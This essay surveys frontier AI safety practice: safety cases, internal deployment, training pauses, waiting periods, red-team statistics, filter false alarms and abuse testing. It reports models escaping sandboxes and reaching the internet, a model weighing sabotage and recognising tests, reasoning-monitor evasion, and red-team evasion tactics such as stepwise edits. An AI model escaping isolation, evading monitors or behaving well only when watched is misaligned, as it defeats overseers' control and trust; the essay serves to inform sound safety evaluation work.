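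OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) goes further and proposes that a developer must produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company treats full safety cases, like those in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

The proposal changes who has to produce the evidence. With a margin and a threshold, training continues unless a test finds a problem. If the developer needs a safety case first, training stops until somebody has made a convincing argument for continuing. Requiring a safety case is better when the tests are weak, because they will often miss problems. It also makes the decision depend more on the judgment of whoever assesses the argument, and the developer employs that person.

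### The case for testing before staff use the model

Testing this early matters largely because a model may do harm before its release. In January 2025, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates advanced models, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. METR contrasts AI with cars, toys and medical devices, for which testing before sale works because the main danger is to the customer.

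METR gives three reasons to test this early. Someone may steal the model and misuse it, and testing in the week before launch does little to prevent that. Employees may misuse it themselves, for ideological or practical reasons, while nobody outside the company knows the model exists. The model may also pursue unintended goals while staff are using it, or even during training.

METR notes in a footnote that a company can end the risk from public or staff use of a model by stopping that use, but it can't remove the risk of theft by stopping a training run, because somebody can still copy the parameters already trained. This supports the advice from Campos and colleagues to prepare protection against theft before the run begins.

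METR therefore asks developers to forecast capabilities, to avoid building models that their safeguards can't handle, and at a minimum to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It also wants them to disclose how they make these decisions, even for models they never release. METR still considers testing before release necessary, but not sufficient.

METR argued from what could happen and cited no cases. The argument about insiders is also open to some doubt, because staff are far fewer than customers, and the company knows their names and can log everything they do. But staff may have access to more dangerous versions of the model. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* points out that evaluators often work with "helpful-only" variants, which lack the public product's guardrails.

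Eighteen months later, in July 2026, OpenAI models with their guardrails removed escaped from an isolated environment during a cyber capability test and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and content. According to Transformer, the public had no access to the versions involved.

This was a malfunction rather than misuse, but it shows why the test environment has to be secure before the first serious cyber test. Capability evaluations require a model without safeguards, so only the environment can contain it. If the developer waits to secure the environment until a test shows that the model is dangerous, that test may already have caused harm.

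### Internal deployment as a decision point

During training, a small group works with the model in closed environments. Once the model is deployed internally, many more people use it, and it has access to real code, real messages and often the internet. This change is large enough to need its own approval from a named person who can refuse.

The reviewer needs the latest capability results, including the allowance for weak elicitation. They should also ask which version staff will get. Most employees have no reason to use a model without filters, and the few who do can work in a separate environment with closer monitoring. The reviewer must then check that the company logs what people ask, that somebody reads the alerts, and that the protection against theft is strong enough for what the model can do.

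OpenAI's experience in the spring and summer of 2026 shows why a single approval isn't enough. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an OpenAI model designed to work alone for very long periods. A limited group of staff used it under monitoring, and it behaved in unwanted ways that the existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, added monitoring of whole sessions instead of single actions, and restored limited access.

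Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged those they missed to be low in severity. But it had designed the safeguards in response to the same kind of failure, so the replay is weak evidence that they would catch other kinds. The more useful lesson is that access was easy to withdraw because it was still narrow when the problems appeared.

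A similar approach works for misuse. A developer could start with a small group of staff, ask some of them to try to misuse the model, and give more people access only after the monitoring has caught their attempts. This would test the company's alerts under real conditions, which a laboratory refusal test cannot do.

Other parts of the industry are moving in this direction. Anthropic has delayed the full internal deployment of one of its frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) made risk assessment the first of five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that he wants companies to assess risk when they start training a frontier model, when staff start to use it, and before release.

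### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's whole process, divided into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review to move to the next stage, and OpenAI evaluates both the model and its safeguards at every stage.

| Stage | Who uses the model | What the company mainly relies on |
| --- | --- | --- |
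| Research | Researchers, in sealed environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees doing practical work | The model's own behaviour, controls on the system, monitoring |
| External deployment | People and organisations more broadly | The same, with protections suited to wider access |

In the research stage, OpenAI assumes it can't yet trust the model to behave well. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, in layers of isolation that limit what a model can do on its own machine and cut the whole cluster off from the outside. The company tests the isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to escape.

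Internal deployment loosens many of these restrictions. Employees can give the model wider access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. At this stage OpenAI watches particularly for attempts to get round security limits and for sensitive information going where it shouldn't. Those checks also help against a dishonest employee, who, like a misbehaving model, would have to move data out of the company.

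An outsider should examine how independent the reviews are. OpenAI says that its internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This wording allows a model to move from research to staff use without either body looking at it. To judge a particular review, an outsider would need to know who conducted it, what evidence they saw, and whether they have ever said no.

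### The training pauses of August and September

OpenAI stopped work twice before it published this description. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives two reasons, the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, and meanwhile used smaller runs to study how the models behaved and whether its safeguards worked.

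The company assessed workloads individually before letting them resume, applied the strictest controls to Astra and other cyber work, and gave priority to moving safety research into the secured environments. This order makes sense because stopping all work also stops work on safeguards.

OpenAI also aims for its monitoring to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, the responsible teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing used to run the models it covers.

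The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model in training bypassed the network isolation and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reported. The company has since built a system that can halt the output of research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop order. It works at the level of the machines that run the models, so it works even if a research team hasn't built its own off switch.

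The September incident shows that the August repairs left at least one gap. A pause gives engineers time, but its length is little evidence of whether the repairs worked, so a developer should base the decision to restart on the results of a new attempt to break out. Both pauses had more to do with models acting on their own than with misuse, but they show that a large company can stop training partway through.

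### Waiting periods

A decision point depends on someone's judgement of the evidence. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that, given the current state of risk assessment, contested judgement calls are unavoidable when a government decides whether to block a model. A fixed waiting period at least avoids an argument about the scores, because the developer has to wait a set number of days whatever the results.

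The current proposals mainly aim to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better successors with little or no human involvement. They also help address misuse by giving people time to examine a new model.

| Rule | Length | What has to wait | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's experiment | 14 days | Using the new model to make future models more capable | Too short for a full outside evaluation |
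| Amodei's proposal for a law | 60 to 90 days at first | The same, for models with significantly greater capabilities | Someone must decide what counts as significant |
| Registration with an auditor | A fixed number of days | Using the registered checkpoint in research | Every fix may restart the clock |
| Public models only | Until public release | Using any unreleased model in capabilities research | It rewards early release |

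On 30 November 2026, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the promise. Security and safety researchers can use the model during that time if Anthropic has confirmed that it is safe for internal use, according to Mynavi News.

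Two weeks is short compared with how long outside testing takes. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most severe risks and evaluation methods. Fourteen calendar days contain about ten business days. METR received access to OpenAI's GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August. A 14-day wait starting on the day METR got access would have ended eight days before it shared those results.

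Häggström calls the offer inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. At 14 days each, the waits would add up to 84 days. In Lifland's model, if Anthropic kept to the 14 days throughout, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. One likely reason these delays are shorter is that researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. Lifland still thinks the experiment is worthwhile, partly as practice.

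Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), a sceptical newsletter post, objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as capabilities research and what is exempt as safety work. The two are hard to separate even in good faith, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more useful. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. An evaluator with access to the logs could check when staff first used a model and for what, which would answer much of the objection if the evaluator were free to publish its findings.

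Amodei wants the law to make every frontier developer wait longer, for 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend that substantially. Sixty days would cover an evaluation of 20 business days and leave about a month to fix any problems it found. Lifland estimates that a wait of this length, starting in January 2027 and applying to every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. He stresses that both estimates are very uncertain, and he would like a longer wait.

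The proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so someone again has to judge which models qualify. A developer that releases many small improvements could argue that none of them is significant. Lifland's estimate assumes that the wait applies to all of them, and the real delay would be shorter if some were exempt.

**Registration with an auditor.** Under this proposal, the period starts when the developer registers a checkpoint with an outside auditor. The developer could send a digital fingerprint instead of the model itself. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the model file, and any change to the file changes the code. The auditor would record the date and later compare the fingerprint with that of the model in use.

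This establishes when the wait began without anyone having to decide whether a model advances the frontier. It doesn't show that staff haven't used the checkpoint during the wait, so the auditor also needs trustworthy records of which models ran on the company's machines. Developers also change their models all the time, which is a harder problem. If every change starts a new wait, a team that finds a security flaw on day 50 has a reason not to fix it. But exempting small changes would let a developer register a weak checkpoint early and keep improving it. A workable rule would probably exempt repairs that the auditor has approved and limit how far scores may rise before the developer must register the model again.

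The opposing proposal would let a developer use only publicly released models in its own capabilities research. This would prevent the company from gaining a private lead from a model that outsiders have never seen. Its researchers would work with a fully tested version with its filters in place, which would also give insiders fewer opportunities for misuse.

*Beware delaying public deployment* (AI Futures Notes, 2026) makes a related argument against delaying public release unless the developer also delays development and internal use. One of its examples is Anthropic's delay of Mythos. If a company withholds a model from the public but keeps using it for research, the delay protects the public from misuse by customers while the company continues to develop its next model.

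When a model could be severely misused, though, tying research to public release creates a bad incentive, because a developer that can't use its best model until the public has it will want to release it sooner. With Mythos, that could have exposed unknown software flaws to attackers before the cybersecurity firms had patched them. The rule would also need an exemption for safety testing, since nobody can evaluate an unreleased model without running it. That exemption would bring back the dispute about which work counts as safety research.

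None of these waits protects against theft, because the parameters exist from the first day. A wait that restricts only capabilities research also doesn't keep a dishonest employee away from the model. A wait meant to reduce misuse should cover general staff access too, with exceptions for the testers and the people who build the safeguards. It should also end only when the tests are complete, so that a developer can't let 60 days pass without testing and then proceed.

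Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next model's training addresses theft more directly. One purpose is to better protect the model's parameters, and the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Lifland estimates that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues. It is still well timed as preparation against theft, because there is no new model to steal yet. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic says it used the delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though outsiders can't tell from that count how many would have let a thief reach the model.

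## Before release: testing for help with serious attacks

A near-final model has almost all the abilities it will have on release, and the developer has at least a first version of the model's refusals, filters and account checks. Testers can now measure how much the model would help someone attempting severe misuse, and how much of that help would get past the safeguards. They often have only weeks, so the order of the tests matters.

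### The order of the tests

Automated tests come first because they are cheap to run and help specialists decide where to look. In biology, most are sets of questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on portions of this test, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61%.

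To test whether a model can help with cyberattacks, developers use tasks ranging from single puzzles to simulated networks. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) covers both, with Pattern Labs as the outside partner. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which takes 32 steps to capture and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. In the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, Claude Mythos Preview is the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. CyberScoop describes these simulated networks as small and undefended, so finishing one is weaker evidence that a model could capture the network of a company whose security staff are watching.

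The next step is expert red-teaming, in which specialists question the model freely, follow up on its answers, and judge whether an attacker could use them. Test scores can't replace that judgement. When Google tested Gemini 3 Pro, the model's multiple-choice scores on weapons topics went up. But its answers to open-ended questions, though mostly accurate, added little to what was already on the web and lacked the detail a modestly funded attacker would need, according to Google's findings as quoted by thezvi in *Gemini 3*.

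Researchers then run trials with people, giving some participants the model and others only the internet, and compare what the two groups achieve. A trial measures uplift more directly than any other test, but it is slow, and a developer may have to run it on an earlier model or checkpoint.

Testers evaluate the safeguards after the capability tests because they need to know what the safeguards have to stop. If the red team found that the model is most useful for rescuing failed experiments, the test requests should concentrate on that. The safeguards team can still start on the obvious requests while other tests are running.

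Finally, testers repeat what tests they can on the exact version the developer will ship, a step that is easy to skip. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) states that all its evaluations used a "near-final release checkpoint", and even small differences between versions can matter. CyberScoop reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulation that no model had solved before. The earlier checkpoint's 3 of 10 is close enough that the rise could be chance, but chance is less likely to explain the second simulation.

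Specialised versions of a model need to be tested again. In 2025, a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company would publish a fuller safety report once per model family. A critic warned that this might leave out versions adapted for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original. In the last week before launch, testers can rerun the automated tests and the safeguard evaluation, and give the red team a few days with whatever has changed, though there is no time to repeat a laboratory trial.

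Developers differ in how much of this testing they do, or at least report. In mid-2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counted more than ten evaluations of biological and chemical risk for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, including an uplift trial and red-teaming by outside experts. It found none for DeepSeek's R1.

### Results with and without safeguards

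Testers need both sets of results because, as with Astra's refusal rate, the damage a leak can cause depends on what the unguarded model can do.

Refusals are trained into the model, so switching off the filters doesn't produce an unguarded version. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the guarded model with a "helpful-only" version that the developer has trained to answer every request. Testers grade each of the guarded model's answers from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the helpful-only version). Because both versions face the same requests, the difference between them measures what the safeguards contribute.

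| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What the developer can conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Little help | Little help | Risk is low even if the safeguards fail, provided the testers tried hard enough |
| Much help | Little help | Safety depends on the safeguards and on protection against theft |
| Much help | Much help | The model is not ready for general release |
| Little help | Much help | Something is wrong with the tests, probably weak elicitation of the unguarded model |
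| Not tested | Little help | Nobody knows what a thief or a successful evader would get |

Some people will have legitimate access to the model without its guardrails. Google is giving selected cyber defenders and its own teams a version of Gemini 4 Argon without cyber guardrails, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). Refusal rates on the public version don't measure what those users could do with theirs. To prevent misuse by them, Google depends on choosing the right people and monitoring how they use the model.

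### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Trials with people began with written tasks. In January 2024, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* reported on a trial with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, whom OpenAI randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. GPT-4 raised accuracy scores by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither increase was statistically significant. OpenAI noted that information alone isn't enough to make a biological threat, and the study didn't test whether anyone could physically make one.

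*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a laboratory study in which 153 people with minimal experience in biology attempted tasks relevant to producing a virus. Four of the 77 who could use AI models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The researchers registered the study in advance and had the results judged independently, which makes it unlikely that they chose a convenient analysis afterwards.

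The trial found no significant uplift, but with only nine successes it couldn't measure uplift precisely. A standard calculation from these counts gives a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of the two success rates, so the models could have cut the novices' chances by four-fifths or nearly tripled them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%, the researchers would have needed roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as they had.

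Having a chatbot in mid-2025 did not make most beginners competent laboratory workers, since about 95% of those who had one still failed. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A beginner has no way to spot such answers until the experiment fails. For a release decision, a high score on a virology test is therefore poor evidence on its own that a model would enable a novice to complete the practical work.

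A separate study by Scale AI supports this. Novices using AI models scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about half of what the latest models scored on their own. The two scores didn't come from the same set of models, so some of the gap may come from newer models being better. But people who don't know what to ask or which answer to trust probably miss much of the help a model could give them.

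The trial can't show that a model released in late 2026 is safe, because participants used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may make fewer plausible-sounding mistakes or be better at detecting a beginner's errors. It also doesn't show what trained biologists could do with a model, or how much a model could help with cyberattacks, where it can carry out much of the work itself. Any practical trial would be too small to reliably detect very rare successes. If a model raised a novice's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, a trial of this size would most likely produce no successes in either group.

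A trial takes much longer than the final weeks of testing, so its results will usually be about an older model. A developer could rerun a shorter trial on each generation and compare the results with the automated scores. If the scores keep rising and the trial results don't, the developer has grounds to discount the scores. If both start to rise, the developer should stop relying on the earlier trial's finding.

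### The tests of Gemini 4 Argon

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses three kinds of severe misuse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. For each, Google describes its threat models, compares Gemini 4 Argon with a threshold, and reports independent outside testing.

The threat models determine the thresholds. According to its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then sets each critical capability level at the minimum capability a model would need to cause that harm. The *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, from a year before Argon, describes this process for cyberattacks. Google studied several high-impact attacks, worked with specialists to estimate what each step cost the attacker, and considered how much AI might reduce that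 cost.

Earlier models stayed below the critical level for cyberattacks, though Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached Google's alert threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro but still stayed below the critical level, according to the model card quoted in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

With Argon, Google saw a significant step up and could no longer make the same claim. In the summary quoted by thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company "cannot rule out" that the model without safeguards is approaching two misuse thresholds:

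- Cyber Uplift Level 1, at which a model could significantly help people pursuing high-impact cyberattacks.
- CBRN Uplift Level 1 for biological information, at which the information a model provides could contribute to severe harm.

Google also could not rule out a third threshold, for a model's ability to evade human oversight, which concerns malfunction more than misuse. "Approaching" means that Google could not rule out these abilities from its tests, not that it has found Argon to have them. It added safeguards in response.

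Other developers had earlier taken precautions without conclusive evidence of danger. When OpenAI released an agent that could act on a user's behalf, it said in *ChatGPT agent* that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it took precautions anyway. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not clearly rule out the risk, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

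A low score on a biology test can rule out a danger, because a model that fails easy questions is unlikely to be much help to an attacker. A high score doesn't establish the danger, because the questions leave out much of the work an attack involves. Epoch AI found that models quickly reach the ceiling of the public benchmarks most often used for biological risk, and that the implications for real danger are uncertain. Once a model gets nearly everything right, testers can no longer rule out the danger this easily, and they still have no way to confirm it.

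Google tested Argon's safeguards separately for cyberattacks and for weapons. It measured their coverage, which is broadly the range of harmful requests they recognise, and their robustness against people trying to get round them. It used its own method to rate how serious a successful evasion is. Help Net Security reported that teams inside and outside the company attacked the safeguards before the wider release.

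The report runs to 217 pages, but it doesn't always give outsiders what they need to check its conclusion. thezvi found many scores with no indication of what they meant. He also objected that Google sometimes compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, apparently picking whichever made Argon look better. The threshold assessment for manipulation takes up about 11 pages, and the one for cyberattacks about two. Google may have good reason to publish less about a cyber danger, but readers then have to take more of the conclusion on trust.

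According to thezvi, developers are moving towards "holistic" assessments, running many tests and then judging the overall picture. He thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture and fails completely in one that only wants to look safe.

### What 300 failed attempts prove

Suppose a red team makes 300 independent attempts to get a dangerous answer from a guarded model, and all of them fail. Results with no successes are common, and they don't prove that the safeguards can't fail, though people easily read them that way.

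If all 300 attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. With a success rate of p per attempt, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300, which is 5% when p is about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this limit.

If 1% of attempts succeed, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To bring the upper limit on the success rate down to 0.1%, the red team would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

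The hardest condition to meet is that the attempts be independent. If ten testers each repeat one idea 30 times with small changes, the result is closer to ten attempts than to 300. Even if all ten fail, the upper limit on the success rate, at 95% confidence, is about 26%. A report on red-teaming should therefore give the number of testers and distinct approaches as well as the number of attempts. Even 300 very different attempts would not cover attacks the testers didn't think of.

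### From red-team effort to attackers' success

A success rate per attempt doesn't show how many real attackers would cause harm, because some would give up after an hour and others would continue for months. Clymer and colleagues propose a way to use red-team results to estimate how much harm a model would add, and to build a safety case around that estimate. Their example uses a hypothetical developer and hypothetical numbers.

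Experts in the threat first write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need. Red team members then try to get useful answers from the model. For each tester, the developer plots how many requests the model has usefully answered after each hour of effort. If the safeguards are good, the time needed rises steeply with the number of requests answered.

The developer tests some protections, such as account bans, separately. Red-teamers would lose much of their testing time if they had to keep opening new accounts, so in the main test the system leaves their accounts open and adds a time penalty for each ban it would have imposed. A different team measures how long it takes to get another account, and the developer uses that measurement to set the penalty.

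The next step compares the time a safeguard costs with the time an attacker is willing to spend. The estimated risk is

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts expected each year, D is the average damage if one succeeds, f(t) describes how long attackers keep going, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The integral is the average chance of success over all attackers. The developer estimates the risk with no model available and with the guarded model, and the difference is the harm the model adds.

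Clymer and colleagues find p(t) for the guarded model by shifting the curve for the unguarded one. If an attacker makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days with the unguarded model. Safeguards add E(r) days, a delay estimated from the red team's results, so the attacker reaches the same chance of success after r/Q + E(r) days.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Ten people a year each make one attempt and give up after 60 days. Without any model, each has a 1% chance of success. With the unguarded model, the chance would be 2% after 20 days and 5% after 60. An attacker makes five requests a day, or 100 in 20 days, and the red team's results imply that getting those 100 answered despite the safeguards takes 40 extra days. An attacker using the guarded model therefore needs all 60 days to reach a 2% chance. The expected number of successes a year is 0.1 with no model,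 0.5 with the unguarded model and 0.2 with the guarded one. The safeguards remove three-quarters of the added risk, and the developer still has to decide whether the remaining 0.1 extra successes a year is acceptable.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on how good the red team is. Clymer and colleagues want the developer to pay red-teamers large sums for success, give them at least the resources a real novice would have, and hire people with no other financial interest in the result, such as shares in the company. They also want the testing to continue after release, because many more people will then be looking for weaknesses.

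A weakness that removes all the safeguards may still appear. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable level after such a failure, because attackers need time to complete their work. A developer that can repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would stay below that level. Those periods depend on made-up inputs, but a developer can run the same calculation with its own.

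The safety case covers only novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and it assumes that they need at least two weeks and many requests to cause great harm. Clymer and colleagues accept that the safety case is hard to justify where a few requests could cause great harm, or where the harm comes too quickly for the developer to react. It would therefore suit Astra's largely autonomous cyber capabilities poorly.

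Most of the other inputs come from expert opinion. Nobody has good data on how many people attempt a biological attack each year, or how long they persist. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and advise choosing values that are cautious, but not so cautious that the model constantly raises false alarms. The calculation is still useful because critics can see which number they disagree with. If doubling the assumed number of attempts would reverse the decision, the safety case is too weak to support a release.

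### What a filter does to harmless requests

A developer who keeps adding filters until almost nothing harmful gets through will also block many harmless requests, even if the filters are very accurate, because nearly all requests are harmless. In an invented example, users send 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless ones would block 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

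| | Harmful | Harmless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Blocked | 95 | about 10,000 |
| Let through | 5 | about 9,989,900 |

Fewer than 1% of the blocked requests are harmful. A developer that closed an account after every block would close accounts over about 105 harmless requests for each harmful one. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, 99.9% of what the same filter blocked would be harmful, so the filter would look almost perfect. Testers therefore need a large sample of ordinary requests to find out how a filter will perform in practice.

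A second check on the blocked requests can reduce the number of harmless ones refused. If a slower, more careful system kept 95% of the harmful requests blocked and released 95% of the harmless ones, about 90 harmful and 500 harmless requests would remain blocked. The second check would let through about five more harmful requests and 9,500 harmless ones. The developer might reject that trade for requests that could contribute to a mass-casualty attack, but would probably accept it for most others.

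False alarms affect some users more than others. A virologist could trigger a biology filter every day that a history teacher may never encounter. In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist complained that the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. This is one person's angry account and doesn't show how often it happened. But an average false-alarm rate across all users would hide this problem, so developers should also report the rate for legitimate users in the affected field.

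### Too little time

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. METR had about three weeks with GPT-5 that July, but one evaluator's time with one model doesn't establish how long other testers now get.

If a serious attempt takes a skilled tester half a day, the 300 attempts in the calculation would take 150 working days. A team of 15 could finish in two weeks, and a team of five would need six. To make 3,000 attempts in six weeks, the developer would need 50 testers. A developer that shortens the testing period without adding testers accepts weaker evidence, because even if it still runs every test on its list, it can make fewer attempts at each.

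A longer period also gives the red team time to learn. Clymer and colleagues want testers to have months to search, as real attackers do. If people new to a safeguard fail to break it in two weeks, that doesn't reliably predict what others will manage in a year. A developer can give the red team some of this extra time by letting it start on the previous model's safeguards, which often share parts with the new ones.

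An outsider cannot judge whether the time was enough without knowing how many days each group of testers had, how many people did the testing, and how many days were left between the final results and launch.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. In a capability evaluation, it might perform below its ability, leading testers to underestimate the danger. In a safeguard evaluation, it might refuse requests that it would fulfil for a real customer.

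Argon recognises tests much more often than Google's earlier models did, according to thezvi, who found evidence both for and against this having a large effect on the results. In one test for malfunction, the model considered sabotaging a piece of software but decided against it, writing in its reasoning, "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". If a model avoids sabotage because researchers may be watching, its good behaviour in the test is weak evidence about what it will do elsewhere. Google's biology chapter has a separate section on test recognition and deliberate underperformance.

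Clymer and colleagues included this problem in their safety case, which requires that the model behave the same way in tests as in use. In 2025 they argued that models did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. That premise now needs new evidence for each model. thezvi reports that Argon can often defeat monitoring of its written reasoning when it has an incentive to, although doing so makes it worse at hard tasks.

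Testers can train an unguarded copy of the model on the dangerous task and see whether its score rises more than the extra training should explain. They can also compare tests in which the model's reasoning mentions being tested with those in which it doesn't. If the model refuses far more often when its reasoning mentions a test, the developer should use the lower refusal rate in its risk estimate. Tests that resemble ordinary use will help too, though the results could still be misleading if the model has learned to hide that it recognizes tests.

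### Single questions and long conversations

Many safeguard tests consist of one harmful request and one answer. They are quick to run and easy to mark, and developers can compare the scores across models. OpenAI reported in its account of ChatGPT agent that recent models scored almost perfectly on its standard set of prohibited requests, so the set was no longer a useful measure of progress.

Severe misuse is unlikely to consist of one question. In Clymer and colleagues' threat model, an attacker works for more than two weeks and returns to the model repeatedly. Testing single questions can't show whether the safeguards still hold late in a long conversation, or whether anyone would notice a worrying pattern across several days. A model could refuse 99% of isolated requests and still give substantial help over a whole project.

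Testers can measure how much a model helps with a serious attack by giving red-teamers a complete task and a realistic amount of time, then having experts assess everything they gathered. Monitoring should run as it would for a customer, so the developer also learns when an alert would have reached a person and how much help the red-teamer had received by then. For example, an alert on day 12 would be of little use if the red-teamer had everything they needed by day 4.

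## Before release: testing for sexual imagery, fraud and harassment

Tests for everyday abuse concentrate on what a single request to the finished product can produce, because one request can be enough to do harm. Preparing a biological attack might take weeks of conversation with a model, but a user can make a fake nude of a classmate with one photo and one sentence, and the people monitoring the model have little chance to intervene before the picture circulates.

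A capability evaluation is less useful here, because the ability that could be misused is usually the one the developer is selling. People want a photo editor that changes clothes realistically and a voice cloner that sounds like the speaker. Testing either without safeguards would mostly confirm that the product works. The developer needs to know how well the product separates ordinary use from abuse, and the request alone is often not enough to tell them apart. "Put her in a bikini" could come from a swimwear shop with a paid model, or from a stranger who has copied somebody's profile picture.

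The harm also comes from many small uses. On a popular product, even a safeguard that fails only once in a thousand abusive requests could fail every day, each time with a different victim.

Product features matter as much as the model, and testers who examine only the model will miss how those features can enable harassment. An edited photo may never reach the person in it if only the requester can see it. But if the same model posts the result publicly under the victim's own photo, the developer has built a tool for harassment.

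### Reviewing one feature at a time

A feature-level review starts with a list of the abuses a new feature would make easy. For each one, testers write down who would do it, who the target would be, what the abuser would upload and where the result would go. They then attempt each abuse on the complete product, and the developer compares the results with launch criteria it set beforehand. The criteria below are invented examples for a feature that edits uploaded photos and can add speech.

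| Use | What testers try | Launch criterion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undressing a real adult | Direct requests, euphemisms and series of small edits, on photos of adults who have agreed to the test | No successes with direct requests, at most 2 per 1,000 with disguised ones |
| Sexual images of children | Indirect tests only | Any unexplained failure stops the launch |
| Fake endorsements for scams | Well-known faces and voices combined with investment pitches | At most 5 per 1,000 |
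| Harassment | Many degrading edits of one person, from several accounts | The system notices the pattern within 10 edits |
| Ordinary editing | Holiday photos, swimwear catalogues, medical pictures | At most 2% refused |

Testers should vary the uploaded images as much as the prompts. A filter may work on a studio portrait but fail on a blurred photo of three people, or detect a celebrity but no one else. Testers should also split a forbidden edit into steps, since a system that blocks a request to remove a dress may still shorten it in four successive edits. The test set should also include prompts in other languages.

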